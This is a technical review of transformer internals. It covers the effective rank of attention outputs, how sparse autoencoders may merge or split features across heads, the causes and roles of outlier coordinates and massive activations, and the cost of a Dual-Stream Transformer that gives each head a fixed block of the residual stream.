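
Wang and colleagues report that attention outputs use about 60% of the available dimensions, while feed-forward outputs and the residual stream use about 90%. The table lists effective ranks for the middle layers of several models, with each rank as a percentage of the model's width in brackets.

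| Model and text | Width | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
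| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention outputs of three layers had effective ranks of 2,351 to 2,654 out of 4,096, or 57% to 65%, compared with 88% to 89% for the residual stream. Throughout the table, the attention output has a lower effective rank than the feed-forward output, but in Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the stream's effective rank is lower than the attention output's.

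Part of the reduction comes from the output projection, W_O. Wang and colleagues split the variation along each output direction into two factors: how much the concatenated head outputs vary in the corresponding direction, and how strongly W_O amplifies or shrinks that variation. The weakest output directions are weak mainly because W_O shrinks them. W_O is therefore far from the identity matrix in the worked example, which leaves every number unchanged.

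Wang and colleagues suggest that the effective rank is low because different heads write to overlapping subspaces. This is plausible, but the rank could be low without any overlap. GPT-2 small's 515 dimensions could come from twelve separate blocks, with each head using about 43 of its 64 dimensions. Counting the dimensions that each head's output fills by itself would distinguish the two cases. If those counts added up to much more than 515, the heads would be sharing dimensions.

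### Could the autoencoder create the spread?

An autoencoder is trained to minimize its own loss, so it can learn a feature that looks spread over several heads when the model has a separate feature in each. Suppose three heads each write their own feature and the three features always occur together. If the autoencoder represents them as three features, each with an activation of 1, the penalty is 3. One merged feature can represent the same activity with an activation of √3, or about 1.73, because three perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of that length. The penalty therefore favours the merged feature, even if later layers use the three signals separately.

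The same problem affects the comparison by Jermyn and colleagues. If features in two to four heads often occur together, a transcoder limited to one head per feature needs two to four times as many active features, which is roughly what they found. But this wouldn't obviously explain why the single-head features were also harder to interpret, so the count isn't their only evidence that individual features really are spread across heads.

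Autoencoders can also hide the spread of content across heads. If one head carries a piece of content in some texts and a different head carries it in others, the autoencoder may learn two features, each concentrated in one head, for what the rest of the model treats as one. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their survey of heads deliberately selects features that depend mostly on one head, so it misses behaviour that several heads produce together.

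Feature counts can also mislead. Each feature can write along only one direction, so the autoencoder must use many features to represent a single behaviour such as copying any repeated token. The 586 features that come mainly from L1H6 may be better described as one behaviour of that head.

Training quality also matters, because an autoencoder with many unused features has fewer left to describe the same content and may be more likely to merge things that belong apart. When Wang and colleagues trained a standard autoencoder with 32,768 features on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about half of the features never became active. Initializing the features inside the subspace that the attention outputs fill reduced the number of inactive features to about four. These autoencoders were trained on the attention output after W_O, so the exact figures don't carry over to the concatenated row.

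The autoencoder's features can still correspond to signals that the model uses. On the indirect-object task, Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 of GPT-2 small whose removal noticeably weakened the model's preference for the right name. The features suggested that the model tracks whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". To test this without the autoencoder, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the repeated name with those from other prompts. The model kept 93% of its preference when the other prompts had different names and positions but the same order around "and", and only about 43% when the sole change was from "and" to "alongside". The experiment did not test how many heads write this signal.

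One way to avoid merged features is to separate the heads by design, as Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) did in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can be misled by words written in an image. For example, it may classify a photo of a cat with the word "Goose" on it as a goose. Their transcoder has a separate encoder for each head, so every feature reads from exactly one slice. A shared decoder then predicts the layer's update after the output projection.

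In some heads, most features responded to lettering, and in others, most responded to objects. When Liu and colleagues turned the lettering heads' attention away from the parts of the image that contain its content, accuracy on misleading images improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1%. The single head is clearly a useful unit for improving accuracy on misleading images.

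But a transcoder of this kind can't discover a feature that several heads write together, because it would split the feature into several separate ones. Still, Liu and colleagues report that separating the heads worked better than using an undivided dictionary of the same capacity. This appears to conflict with the results of Jermyn and colleagues, but Liu's group studied image models and wanted to find heads to suppress, while Jermyn's group studied a language model and counted active features.

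Luger and colleagues, who give the most cautious assessment, suspect that models spread some features over several heads, but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. The "Which" feature probably doesn't meet this standard, since each of its heads may be copying the same information from the same word.

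### What fixed blocks would do to a spread feature

With strict lanes, a later head in lane 1 of the invented example would receive 98% of feature A's strength (5 divided by √26, the length of the whole vector) but only 58% of feature B's (5 divided by √75). If the noise were equally strong in every direction, feature B would be correspondingly harder for this head to detect than for one that could read all three blocks.

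How much this matters depends on why the feature is spread across heads. If three heads each write a usable copy of the same information, a later head can read it from any one of their lanes, though the signal is weaker. If the information exists only in the combination, for example because the feature should count only when two heads agree, no single lane contains it. A component that reads several lanes, such as an ordinary feed-forward network, would have to combine their contents to recover it.

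The name features in layer 9 of GPT-2 small would split in this way. L9H9 would write its part to the tenth block and L9H6 to the seventh, since head numbers start from 0. The split would do little harm to the model's final prediction, because the output matrix reads the whole stream. But L10H9 would read only the part from L9H9, and L10H6 only the part from L9H6.

This applies to features that an ordinary model has already learned. A model trained with fixed blocks from the start could learn to keep each feature inside one head, or to write copies wherever later heads need them. We therefore can't infer from GPT-2's features how well such a model would perform.

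## Single coordinates that stay large through the layers

The signals described so far run along directions that can mix hundreds of coordinates, whereas an outlier coordinate is a single entry of the stream. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes outlier coordinates in GPT-2. In GPT-2 medium, most residual stream values roughly follow a bell curve, both near the input and ten layers in, but a few lie far outside it. For GPT-2 small, Conjecture animated the first 64 coordinates of 64 tokens as they pass through the layers. Two coordinates stand out, one positive and one negative, and they look much the same across tokens and layers.

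These coordinates resemble an engineer's channel because the same coordinate is recognisable at many depths. It's harder to tell whether they carry information. Conjecture reports that setting the outliers to zero has a large effect on the loss, but gives no figure. It suggests they might act as a constant bias, help with normalisation, or give layers a place to write unneeded values. The last idea seems unlikely because, as a commenter on the post implied, erasing unneeded values should do little harm.

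Setting a coordinate to zero can't distinguish between the other explanations. A coordinate that equals 50 on every text carries no information about the text, but later layers were trained with it at 50, so they may fail when it is 0.

### Kurtosis

How many coordinates count as outliers depends on the threshold, so researchers also use a measure that needs none. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the values x₁, x₂ and so on in one token's vector, with mean μ, it is

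kurtosis = average of (x_j − μ)⁴ / (average of (x_j − μ)²)²

The fourth power in kurtosis gives extreme values a lot of weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which some papers subtract to report "excess kurtosis".

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) why the value should be 3 if coordinates are nothing special. In that case, the model should represent each feature along a random direction. Drawing every coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescaling the vector gives a random direction. The stream is a sum of such directions, and a sum of normally distributed values is also normally distributed, so the coordinates of a single token should look like a sample from a normal distribution.

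A single outlier can greatly increase the kurtosis. Suppose 767 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the last coordinate is 30. The kurtosis is then about 224. A random rotation spreads the 30 over all 768 coordinates, changing each by roughly 1.1, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. The rotation preserves the vector's length and the large component, but that component now lies along a mixture of coordinates.

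A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features aligned with coordinates could happen to have normally distributed values. We also can't tell from kurtosis whether the same coordinates are extreme in every layer.

### Ruling out normalisation and precision

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They first counted as an outlier any value above 6 or below −6, a threshold from Tim Dettmers, whose work on large models had prompted the study. Over 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that crossed the threshold at least once. The kurtosis was far above 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution, and they call the distribution "wildly non-Gaussian". When they applied a random rotation to the same vectors, the kurtosis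 was almost exactly 3.

They then looked for something in the model or its training that treats coordinates differently from other directions. Layer normalisation does so by applying a separate gain to each coordinate and subtracting the mean. They trained a model that used one gain for all coordinates and did not subtract the mean. It performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

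Another possible cause of the large coordinates was numerical precision. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding a small signal to a large one loses some of the small signal. A model might avoid this by giving large signals their own coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues mixed large and small signals by rotating the finished model, its loss of about 3.02 nats barely changed. The change was much smaller than the difference between training runs with different random starts.

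Precision could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream:

- In the shared-rotation model, every layer used the same rotation to read from and write to the stream. The stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers use for their own computation, about as strongly as in the original model.
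- In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write used a different rotation. The stream again had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, and the layers' own coordinates had only slightly heavy tails, mostly early in the model.

Both models performed essentially as well as the original. The outliers thus follow the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, and they become large only when many layers share those coordinates. In the independent-rotations model, coordinate 200 in one layer corresponds to a random mixture of coordinates in the next. Since this model still performs well, Transformers evidently don't need individual coordinates to keep the same role from layer to layer, although ordinary training seems to give a few coordinates a lasting role.

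The Adam optimizer's steps depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely remaining cause of the large coordinates, but they did not train a model without it.

### Training without Adam

Caples and Neuhaus ran that experiment. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a set of simple, artificially generated children's stories, with Adam and with SGD with momentum. SGD with momentum averages recent gradients but does not rescale them for each weight. With Adam, excess kurtosis rose above 100. With SGD, it stayed at about 0, even though the model reached the same loss after about 16 times as many steps.

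Caples and Neuhaus consider the question settled. Their result is hard to dispute for this tiny model, but one model can't show that Adam is the only cause of outliers. They also don't explain how Adam makes features line up with coordinates.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested more combinations on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam keeps most of Adam's speed but no longer favours the stream's coordinates.

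They also changed the softmax function by adding 1 to its denominator, which lets a head attend to almost nothing. With ordinary softmax, a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere, usually to the first token. The table gives the average kurtosis and perplexity for each combination. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Gains in normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
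|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One for all coordinates | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One for all coordinates | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One for all coordinates | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
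| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

RMSProp, like Adam, rescales each weight's step, whereas SGD does not. (The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others.) The first five rows therefore support the view that Adam causes the outliers. The last two show that Adam isn't the whole explanation, since outliers return under OrthoAdam if each coordinate has its own gain or if heads have to attend somewhere.

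This also explains why the 2023 test seemed to show that normalisation doesn't cause the outliers. Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains but kept Adam, which can produce outliers without them. Kaul and colleagues kept the gains and neutralised Adam, and the outliers still appeared, so either Adam or the gains is apparently enough to produce them.

The result also holds for larger models. With 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the kurtosis on tokens after the first from 351.9 to 3.0, with about the same perplexity. Milder changes to the optimiser also help. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that kurtosis grew more slowly in models with 130 million parameters when the learning rate was lower, or when the constant in the denominator of Adam's step was larger, which makes the rescaling less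 extreme.

But the large component may still be there. Kurtosis falls to 3 whether a model stops producing a large component or produces one along a mixture of coordinates. In a longer run of the 130-million-parameter model, again with the modified softmax, the largest value on tokens after the first averaged 967.5 across layers with Adam and 261.6 with OrthoAdam. If the model is as wide as GPT-2 small, spreading a component of 967.5 evenly would leave only about 35 in each coordinate, so spreading alone could account for the whole drop. Measuring the size of the stream in whatever direction it is largest would show whether the large component remains.

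### Persistence that comes from addition

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) report in *Transformer Dynamics* that ordinary coordinates persist too, not just outliers. They recorded all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 texts. They took readings before each attention layer and each feed-forward network, or 64 per coordinate for each text. A coordinate's average value tended to keep the same sign through the layers. For most coordinates, values at successive readings were also correlated across texts, at above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and more strongly in later ones. They find this surprising because the stream has no privileged basis.

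It's less surprising once we work out what addition alone would do. Each component adds an update u to the current value x. If u has nothing to do with x, the correlation between x and x + u is

1 / √(1 + r²)

where r is the standard deviation of the update divided by that of the current value. An unrelated update three-quarters as variable as the stream gives a correlation of 0.80. For an update half as variable the correlation is 0.89, and for one a quarter as variable it is 0.97. Correlations above 0.8 therefore require only that each update be somewhat smaller than what has already accumulated.

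Much of the sign persistence could have the same origin. Two normally distributed values with mean zero and a correlation of 0.8 have the same sign about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated values. A coordinate with a constant offset would keep its sign even more often.

The same calculation applies to any direction in the stream, because adding two vectors also adds their components along every direction. The proper comparison would repeat the analysis after randomly rotating the 4,096 coordinates. If the rotated coordinates were just as persistent, the result would reflect residual connections and not anything special about the original coordinates. Fernando and Guitchounts did not report this comparison.

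A coordinate can also have high correlations between neighbouring readings but persist little over the full depth. If every update is unrelated to what came before, the correlations multiply, so a correlation of 0.97 at each of the 63 steps would give a correlation of only about 0.15 between the first and last readings.

Addition also explains why a very large value persists, but not why it became so large or why it sits in a single coordinate.

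### Massive activations as constants

The clearest evidence about what such values do comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which examines extreme cases, often a thousand or more times larger than the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. For a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values at a given depth are this large. The large values appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

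The largest value hardly depends on the text, relative to its size. Over 100 texts, it averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, about 6% of the mean. A typical value averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun and colleagues then took two language models and changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

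| Change to the massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the values ruins both models, while replacing them with their averages does almost nothing. The models therefore depend on these values, but the values carry little information about the particular text. Conjecture's experiment set the coordinates to zero in GPT-2, which can't show whether the model needs information about the text from them or only needs them to stay near their usual values. Replacing those coordinates with their averages would be an easy follow-up.

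Massive activations do indicate that a token is one of the special ones. Normalisation divides the whole vector by a number that depends mostly on the huge coordinates, which shrinks the token's other coordinates almost to zero. The token's keys and values are then nearly the same for every text. Later heads attend to it heavily and add a nearly constant vector to the stream, which Sun and colleagues call an implicit bias.

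To test this explanation, they trained a GPT-2 model in which each head had an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token. The massive activations disappeared, because the extra keys and values supplied the constant that the model would otherwise have stored in the stream. The model performed as well as a standard one.

Massive activations differ from the outlier coordinates in GPT-2, which are large on most tokens. By Dettmers's stricter definition, which also requires a coordinate to be large across enough layers, tokens and texts, LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier coordinates and LLaMA2-13B had 25, none of which had massive activations. Kaul and colleagues' results point to the same distinction. With ordinary softmax, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis only from 514.9 to 446.4 on the first token, but from 141.5 to 20.2 on the others.

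### Coordinates that rescale the others

If outliers on ordinary tokens are not massive activations, they may have another function. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, propose that these outliers act as a volume control. The paper reports coordinates that are persistently large on most tokens in four recent open models, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In Qwen3-235B, one of these coordinates, 1423, also has a massive activation on the first token, so the two kinds of outlier can share a coordinate. GPT-OSS, which gives its heads a learned alternative to attending to the first token, has no massive activations but still has the persistently large coordinates.

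The proposed mechanism relies on RMSNorm, the normalisation used in most recent models, which divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared value. Suppose 767 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 100. The divisor is then about 3.74, so normalisation shrinks the 767 coordinates from 1 to 0.27 and the large one from 100 to 26.7. If the large coordinate's learned gain is 0.004, later layers receive only 0.11 from it.

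The gain in this example is realistic. Qiu and colleagues trained a 24.6-billion-parameter model in which coordinate 304 was persistently large. Its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed close to 1. Conjecture had noticed something similar in GPT-2 medium, where most outlying gains lie towards zero.

Such a coordinate affects every later component that reads the normalised stream, but its own value barely reaches them. This is almost the opposite of a private channel between heads. Qiu and colleagues infer that these coordinates don't carry input-specific content, because the pattern is stable across texts. Differences in a coordinate's size could still convey some information. If it were 50 on one token and 100 on another, the rest of the first token's content would be stronger after normalisation. Checking this would again require replacing the coordinate's value on every token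 with its average.

They also limited the size of values while training models with two billion parameters. Training failed with a limit of 100. With gated attention, in which a learned factor can turn a head's output down, training worked with a limit of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. They then placed small learned gates after each normalisation so that the model could rescale its coordinates directly. The largest value fell from about 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved by 0.006. These models used standard training with Adam, so Adam doesn't force a model to produce outliers as large as usual.

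### Whether the large values are necessary

The volume-control account appears to conflict with the view that outliers are a by-product of training. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress outliers, calls their magnitudes "predominantly optimization artifacts", partly because rotating the basis removes them without loss of performance. This shows only that the large component does not need to align with a single coordinate. When *QuaRot* rotates a finished model to remove outliers, the output stays the same because the model still contains the large component and uses it in the same way.

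Why a model produces large values is a separate question from whether each one sits in a single coordinate. Models seem to need constants for their heads and a way to adjust the strength of signals, and large values provide both unless the architecture offers something better. Whether a large value sits in one coordinate depends mostly on the optimiser and the normalisation gains. The two views are compatible if the model would have produced the large component anyway, and Adam and the gains determine its location.

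Attempts to train large models without outliers also suggest that outliers have several causes. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Outlier-Safe Pre-Training. It replaces Adam with Muon, an optimiser that does not rescale individual coordinates, and uses a single gain in each normalisation. With a further change, it produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had no extreme outliers after training on a trillion tokens. According to the survey, Muon alone was not enough to prevent them, which agrees with the finding that separate gains can bring outliers back. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also points to the softmax and to the feed-forward network used in most recent models, which multiplies two signals together and so can amplify large values.

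### Outliers and the order of heads

Nobody appears to have tested whether the positions of outlier coordinates match the order of heads. There is little reason to expect this, since neither Adam nor the gains depend on the order of the coordinates. An outlier in GPT-2 small is therefore equally likely to fall in any of the twelve blocks.

Conjecture's animation shows the 64 coordinates that would belong to the first head, two of which are outliers. We can't learn more from it because Conjecture does not show the other eleven blocks for comparison.

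*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) links an outlier coordinate to a head by its position. The paper studies the outputs of two late feed-forward networks in BERT, a model with 12 heads and 768 coordinates. Coordinate 180 had the most outliers in both layers. The paper states that this coordinate corresponds to the third head, because each head "operates" on 64 consecutive features. It also shows that the third head often attends to punctuation and separator tokens whose values are close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

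The architecture does not link coordinate 180 to the third head. As with Schallon's claim about BLOOM, the blocks of 64 are divisions of what the heads compute, not of the residual stream they read. Bondarenko and colleagues don't compare the third head with the others in the same layers. They also report similar attention patterns in several heads and say that which heads show them depends on the random initial weights. The third head's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it is specially connected to coordinate 180.

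Their broader explanation doesn't depend on that connection. They argue that to add nothing, a head must give nearly all its attention to tokens with tiny value vectors, which requires very large differences between the scores passed to softmax. Earlier layers produce outliers that create those differences. In line with this, gated attention reduced the largest activation in BERT from 735 to 39 and in the language model OPT-125M from 340 to 8.7, with slightly better perplexity in both.

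Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, at coordinates 1415 and 2533, allow another check on strict lanes. The model has 32 heads and 4,096 coordinates, so each head's block would be 128 wide, and the two coordinates would fall in the 12th and 20th blocks. Only two heads per layer could then read them directly. Yet Kaul and colleagues found that in popular models such as Llama, the first token receives the most attention for up to 98% of all pairs of a head and an attending token.

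This is less decisive than it looks, because normalisation could spread the effect even if the lanes were strict. With such huge values in one lane, normalisation would shrink the first token's numbers in every other lane to almost zero, so the other heads would give that token an attention score close to zero. Sun and colleagues observed that scores for most other tokens are negative, so the first token would still get the most attention. The earlier point that normalisation connects blocks only weakly therefore fails for these tokens, where one lane could affect all the others.

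The gates that Bondarenko and colleagues added to BERT and OPT tie each head to a block of the stream, although the paper doesn't discuss this. Each gate is a small function that sets how much of one head's output to keep. In every layer, the gate's only input is the block of the layer's input with the same number as its head, so the third head's gate receives only the third block of 64 coordinates. Reordering the heads of one layer would therefore change the model's output unless one also reordered the blocks of the stream and the heads of every other layer to match.

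In these models, a large value in the third block could open or close the third head's gate at many depths, so head order could plausibly matter for outliers. One could test this by training several copies from different random starts and checking whether gate i responds to outliers in block i, and whether head i writes to its own block more than expected by chance.

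## A language model built with a fixed block for each head

In all the models described so far, heads could write anywhere in the stream. In the strictest versions of Kerce and Fox's Dual-Stream Transformer, each head has a fixed block of the stream's coordinates. The third head of every layer, for example, can copy content only from the third block and write only to that block. Because the design imposes separate channels, it can't show whether ordinary training produces them, but it does show how much worse a small language model performs with them. The main version has 6 layers, 6 heads and 516 coordinates, so each block is 86 coordinates wide.

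### Two streams

The model splits the residual stream into two vectors of 516 coordinates each. The token stream, x_t, starts as the token embedding, and only attention heads add to it. The context stream, x_e, starts at zero, and only feed-forward networks add to it. The heads compute their queries and keys from the sum x_t + x_e, which the feed-forward networks and the final prediction also use. The heads compute their values from x_t alone.

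The only effect of the split is that heads can't copy anything a feed-forward network wrote. A feed-forward network can still influence where heads attend and the prediction at its own token. If the values also came from the sum, the split would change nothing, because every component would read both streams together.

This design removes the biggest obstacle to keeping channels separate in an ordinary model, because even a fully connected feed-forward network doesn't change the blocks that the heads copy from.

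Kerce and Fox also trained a version with a frozen token stream, in which attention outputs go to the context stream too. Heads in every layer then copy from the original token embeddings, so no head can copy what an earlier head wrote. This rules out V-composition, which links the duplicate-token head to the inhibition heads in GPT-2. An induction circuit could still form, because it relies on K-composition and the keys read both streams.

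Normalisation needed a change as well, because the usual mean and standard deviation connect all the blocks. The Dual-Stream Transformer normalises each head's block separately:

CLN(x)_h = γ_h · (x_h − μ_h) / σ_h + β_h

Here x_h is the h-th block, μ_h and σ_h are the mean and standard deviation of its 86 numbers, and γ_h and β_h are learned gains and shifts. A massive activation in one block would therefore shrink only the other 85 coordinates of that block.

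### Four ways to connect the blocks

Heads copy content using two matrices. One turns the token stream into values, and the other, the output projection, returns the results to the stream. Kerce and Fox compare four types of matrix for these steps. In the table, x_h is an input block and y_k is an output block.

| Type | Formula | Parameters for 6 heads and 516 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | y_k = x_k | 0 |
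| Block-diagonal | y_k = x_k W_k, where W_k is an 86-by-86 matrix | 6 × 86² = 44,376 |
| Kronecker | y_k = Σ_h w_kh x_h, where each w_kh is a single number | 6² = 36 |
| Dense | y_k = Σ_h x_h W_hk, where each W_hk is an 86-by-86 matrix | 516² = 266,256 |

The identity leaves the row (1, 2 | 3, −1) from the earlier two-head example unchanged. A block-diagonal matrix could swap head 1's numbers to give (2, 1 | 3, −1), but it could not move either number to the second block. A Kronecker matrix could add half of head 2's slice to the first block, which gives (2.5, 1.5 | 3, −1). It can mix whole slices across blocks, but it combines each entry only with entries in the same position in other slices.

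The four types don't form the hierarchy Kerce and Fox describe, in which each can do everything the previous one can, because each of the middle two can do something the other can't. A Kronecker matrix can't swap two numbers within a block, and a block-diagonal matrix can't move a slice to another block. Only the identity and block-diagonal matrices keep each head's content in its own block. Kronecker mixing, which Kerce and Fox recommend for most uses, lets every head's content reach all six blocks.

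With block-diagonal matrices, heads with the same number share a lane across layers. An ordinary model with six layers and six heads per layer has 720⁶ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁷) equivalent orders of its heads. With lanes, swapping heads 3 and 5 in one layer requires the same swap in every other layer. That leaves 720 equivalent orders, since which lane takes on which role is still arbitrary.

### What separation costs

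Kerce and Fox trained the models on school materials for mathematics, science and reading, with a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens. The perplexities below are calculated from their losses, assuming the losses are in nats.

| Value and output matrices | Feed-forward networks | Validation loss | Increase in loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – | 11.2 |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% | 11.9 |
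| Block-diagonal | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% | 12.2 |
| Block-diagonal | Block-diagonal | 2.62 | 7.9% | 13.7 |

Separating the heads' content raises the loss by only 0.08. One likely reason is that the token embedding fills all six blocks, so each block starts with its own 86-number description of every token and doesn't have to get it from another block. Separating everything raises the loss by 7.9%, but that figure understates the effect, since perplexity rises by 22%.

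The increase from 2.50 to 2.62 comes from the feed-forward networks. A dense feed-forward network can combine signals from blocks 1 and 4, while the block-diagonal version is effectively six small networks that each take one block as input. Kerce and Fox conclude that mixing in the feed-forward networks contributes more to performance than mixing in attention.

The result doesn't quite establish this, because the only model with separated feed-forward networks also had separated heads. The dense feed-forward networks may have been compensating for the separated heads, in which case part of the extra 0.12 comes from losing that compensation. Testing a model with dense attention and block-diagonal feed-forward networks would help settle this.

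The models also differ in size. If the hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream, as in the configuration in the paper's appendix, separating the feed-forward networks removes about 10.7 million weights, compared with 2.7 million for separating the value and output matrices. A dense feed-forward network with 344 hidden units instead of 2,064 would have the same number of weights as the block-diagonal one, so testing it would show how much of the loss is due to size alone.

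Kronecker mixing did slightly better than block-diagonal mixing with less than a thousandth of the parameters. Kerce and Fox report one loss per configuration, so a difference of 0.02 could be due to chance. But the order was the same in another set of models, which had a frozen token stream and a larger vocabulary. Their losses were 1.80 for dense attention, 1.84 for Kronecker and 1.87 for block-diagonal. This is mild evidence that exchanging content between heads helps more than rearranging it within each head.

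Training could have made the Kronecker matrices close to the identity if the model worked best with the heads kept separate. In the first two layers, the learned weights were instead fairly uniform and close to 1, so every block received roughly the same mixture of all the heads. In the last two layers, some pairs of heads had weights of up to about 3.5, and head 0 exchanged content with many others. Kerce and Fox don't say what values the matrices started from. If they started out uniform, those in the early layers may have changed little during training.

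Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores in the trained models by 16, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense attention and 27% with block-diagonal attention. They suggest that isolated heads can't compensate for each other's mistakes. However, the loss also rose by 27% in a dense model with gated heads, so isolation may not be the reason.

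### What still crosses between blocks

Queries and keys read all the blocks of both streams, even in the most strictly separated version. Kerce and Fox justify this on the grounds that queries and keys only produce attention weights, while the content flows through the values. But attention weights can carry information from one block to another.

Suppose head 3 can attend to two earlier tokens, whose values in block 3 are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a signal in block 5 is positive, the head gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and writes (0.9, 0.1). If the signal is negative, it reverses the weights and writes (0.1, 0.9). Head 3 of a later layer can then read the sign of the signal from block 3 alone, although no head copied a number out of block 5. The inhibition signal in GPT-2 shifts L9H9's attention in a similar way.

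The table shows which steps connect blocks when all the value, output and feed-forward matrices are block-diagonal.

| Step | Connects different blocks? |
|---|---|
| Normalisation inside the layers | No |
| Queries and keys | Yes, through the attention weights |
| Values and output projection | No |
| Feed-forward networks | No |
| Final normalisation and prediction | Yes |

This complicates the zeroing test proposed at the start for ordinary models. Setting the third block to zero in this model would change the queries and keys of all six heads, so it could harm every head even if their content channels were perfectly separate. A better test would zero the block only where heads compute their values.

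### The number of heads

Kerce and Fox also varied the number of heads in models with Kronecker attention and dense feed-forward networks. Their specialisation score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns, so it rises when heads attend to different things. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

| Heads | Specialisation | Entropy | Validation loss |
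|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.80 |

Models with more heads had a slightly lower loss and much more distinct attention patterns. Kerce and Fox attribute this to the constraints that make heads work independently, but they didn't train dense models with the same numbers of heads. Heads in an ordinary Transformer might also become more distinct as their number increases.

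Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives a width of 512 for all these models, which can't be divided evenly among 6 or 12 heads. The six-head model has a loss of 2.84, but the main comparison gives 2.48 for what appears to be the same design, vocabulary and length of training. That gap is larger than the entire increase in loss from separation, so only losses within the same table are safe to compare.

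### Removing a stream

Kerce and Fox then removed one stream at a time from a trained model with Kronecker attention. The loss rose from 2.85 to 3.89 without the token stream, and to 3.12 without the context stream. Replacing the token stream with the embeddings of random tokens raised it to 3.65. They write that random embeddings did more damage than zeros, but the loss was higher with zeros.

The loss of 3.89 is surprisingly low. Without the token stream from the first layer onwards, the model would have no information about the text and could only predict common tokens, which should give a much higher loss. The removal probably took effect late in the model, perhaps just before the prediction. If so, the result shows that the final prediction relies more on the token stream, but it is little evidence of how the heads use either stream. It also isn't evidence about lanes, because removing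 a stream removes all six blocks at once.

### Comparison with an ordinary Transformer

The dense baseline in the main comparison already has two streams, so the increases in loss listed there leave out the effect of the split itself. In a separate comparison with Kronecker attention, a single stream had a loss of 2.58, about 3% lower than the 2.67 for two streams and the 2.66 for the frozen version.

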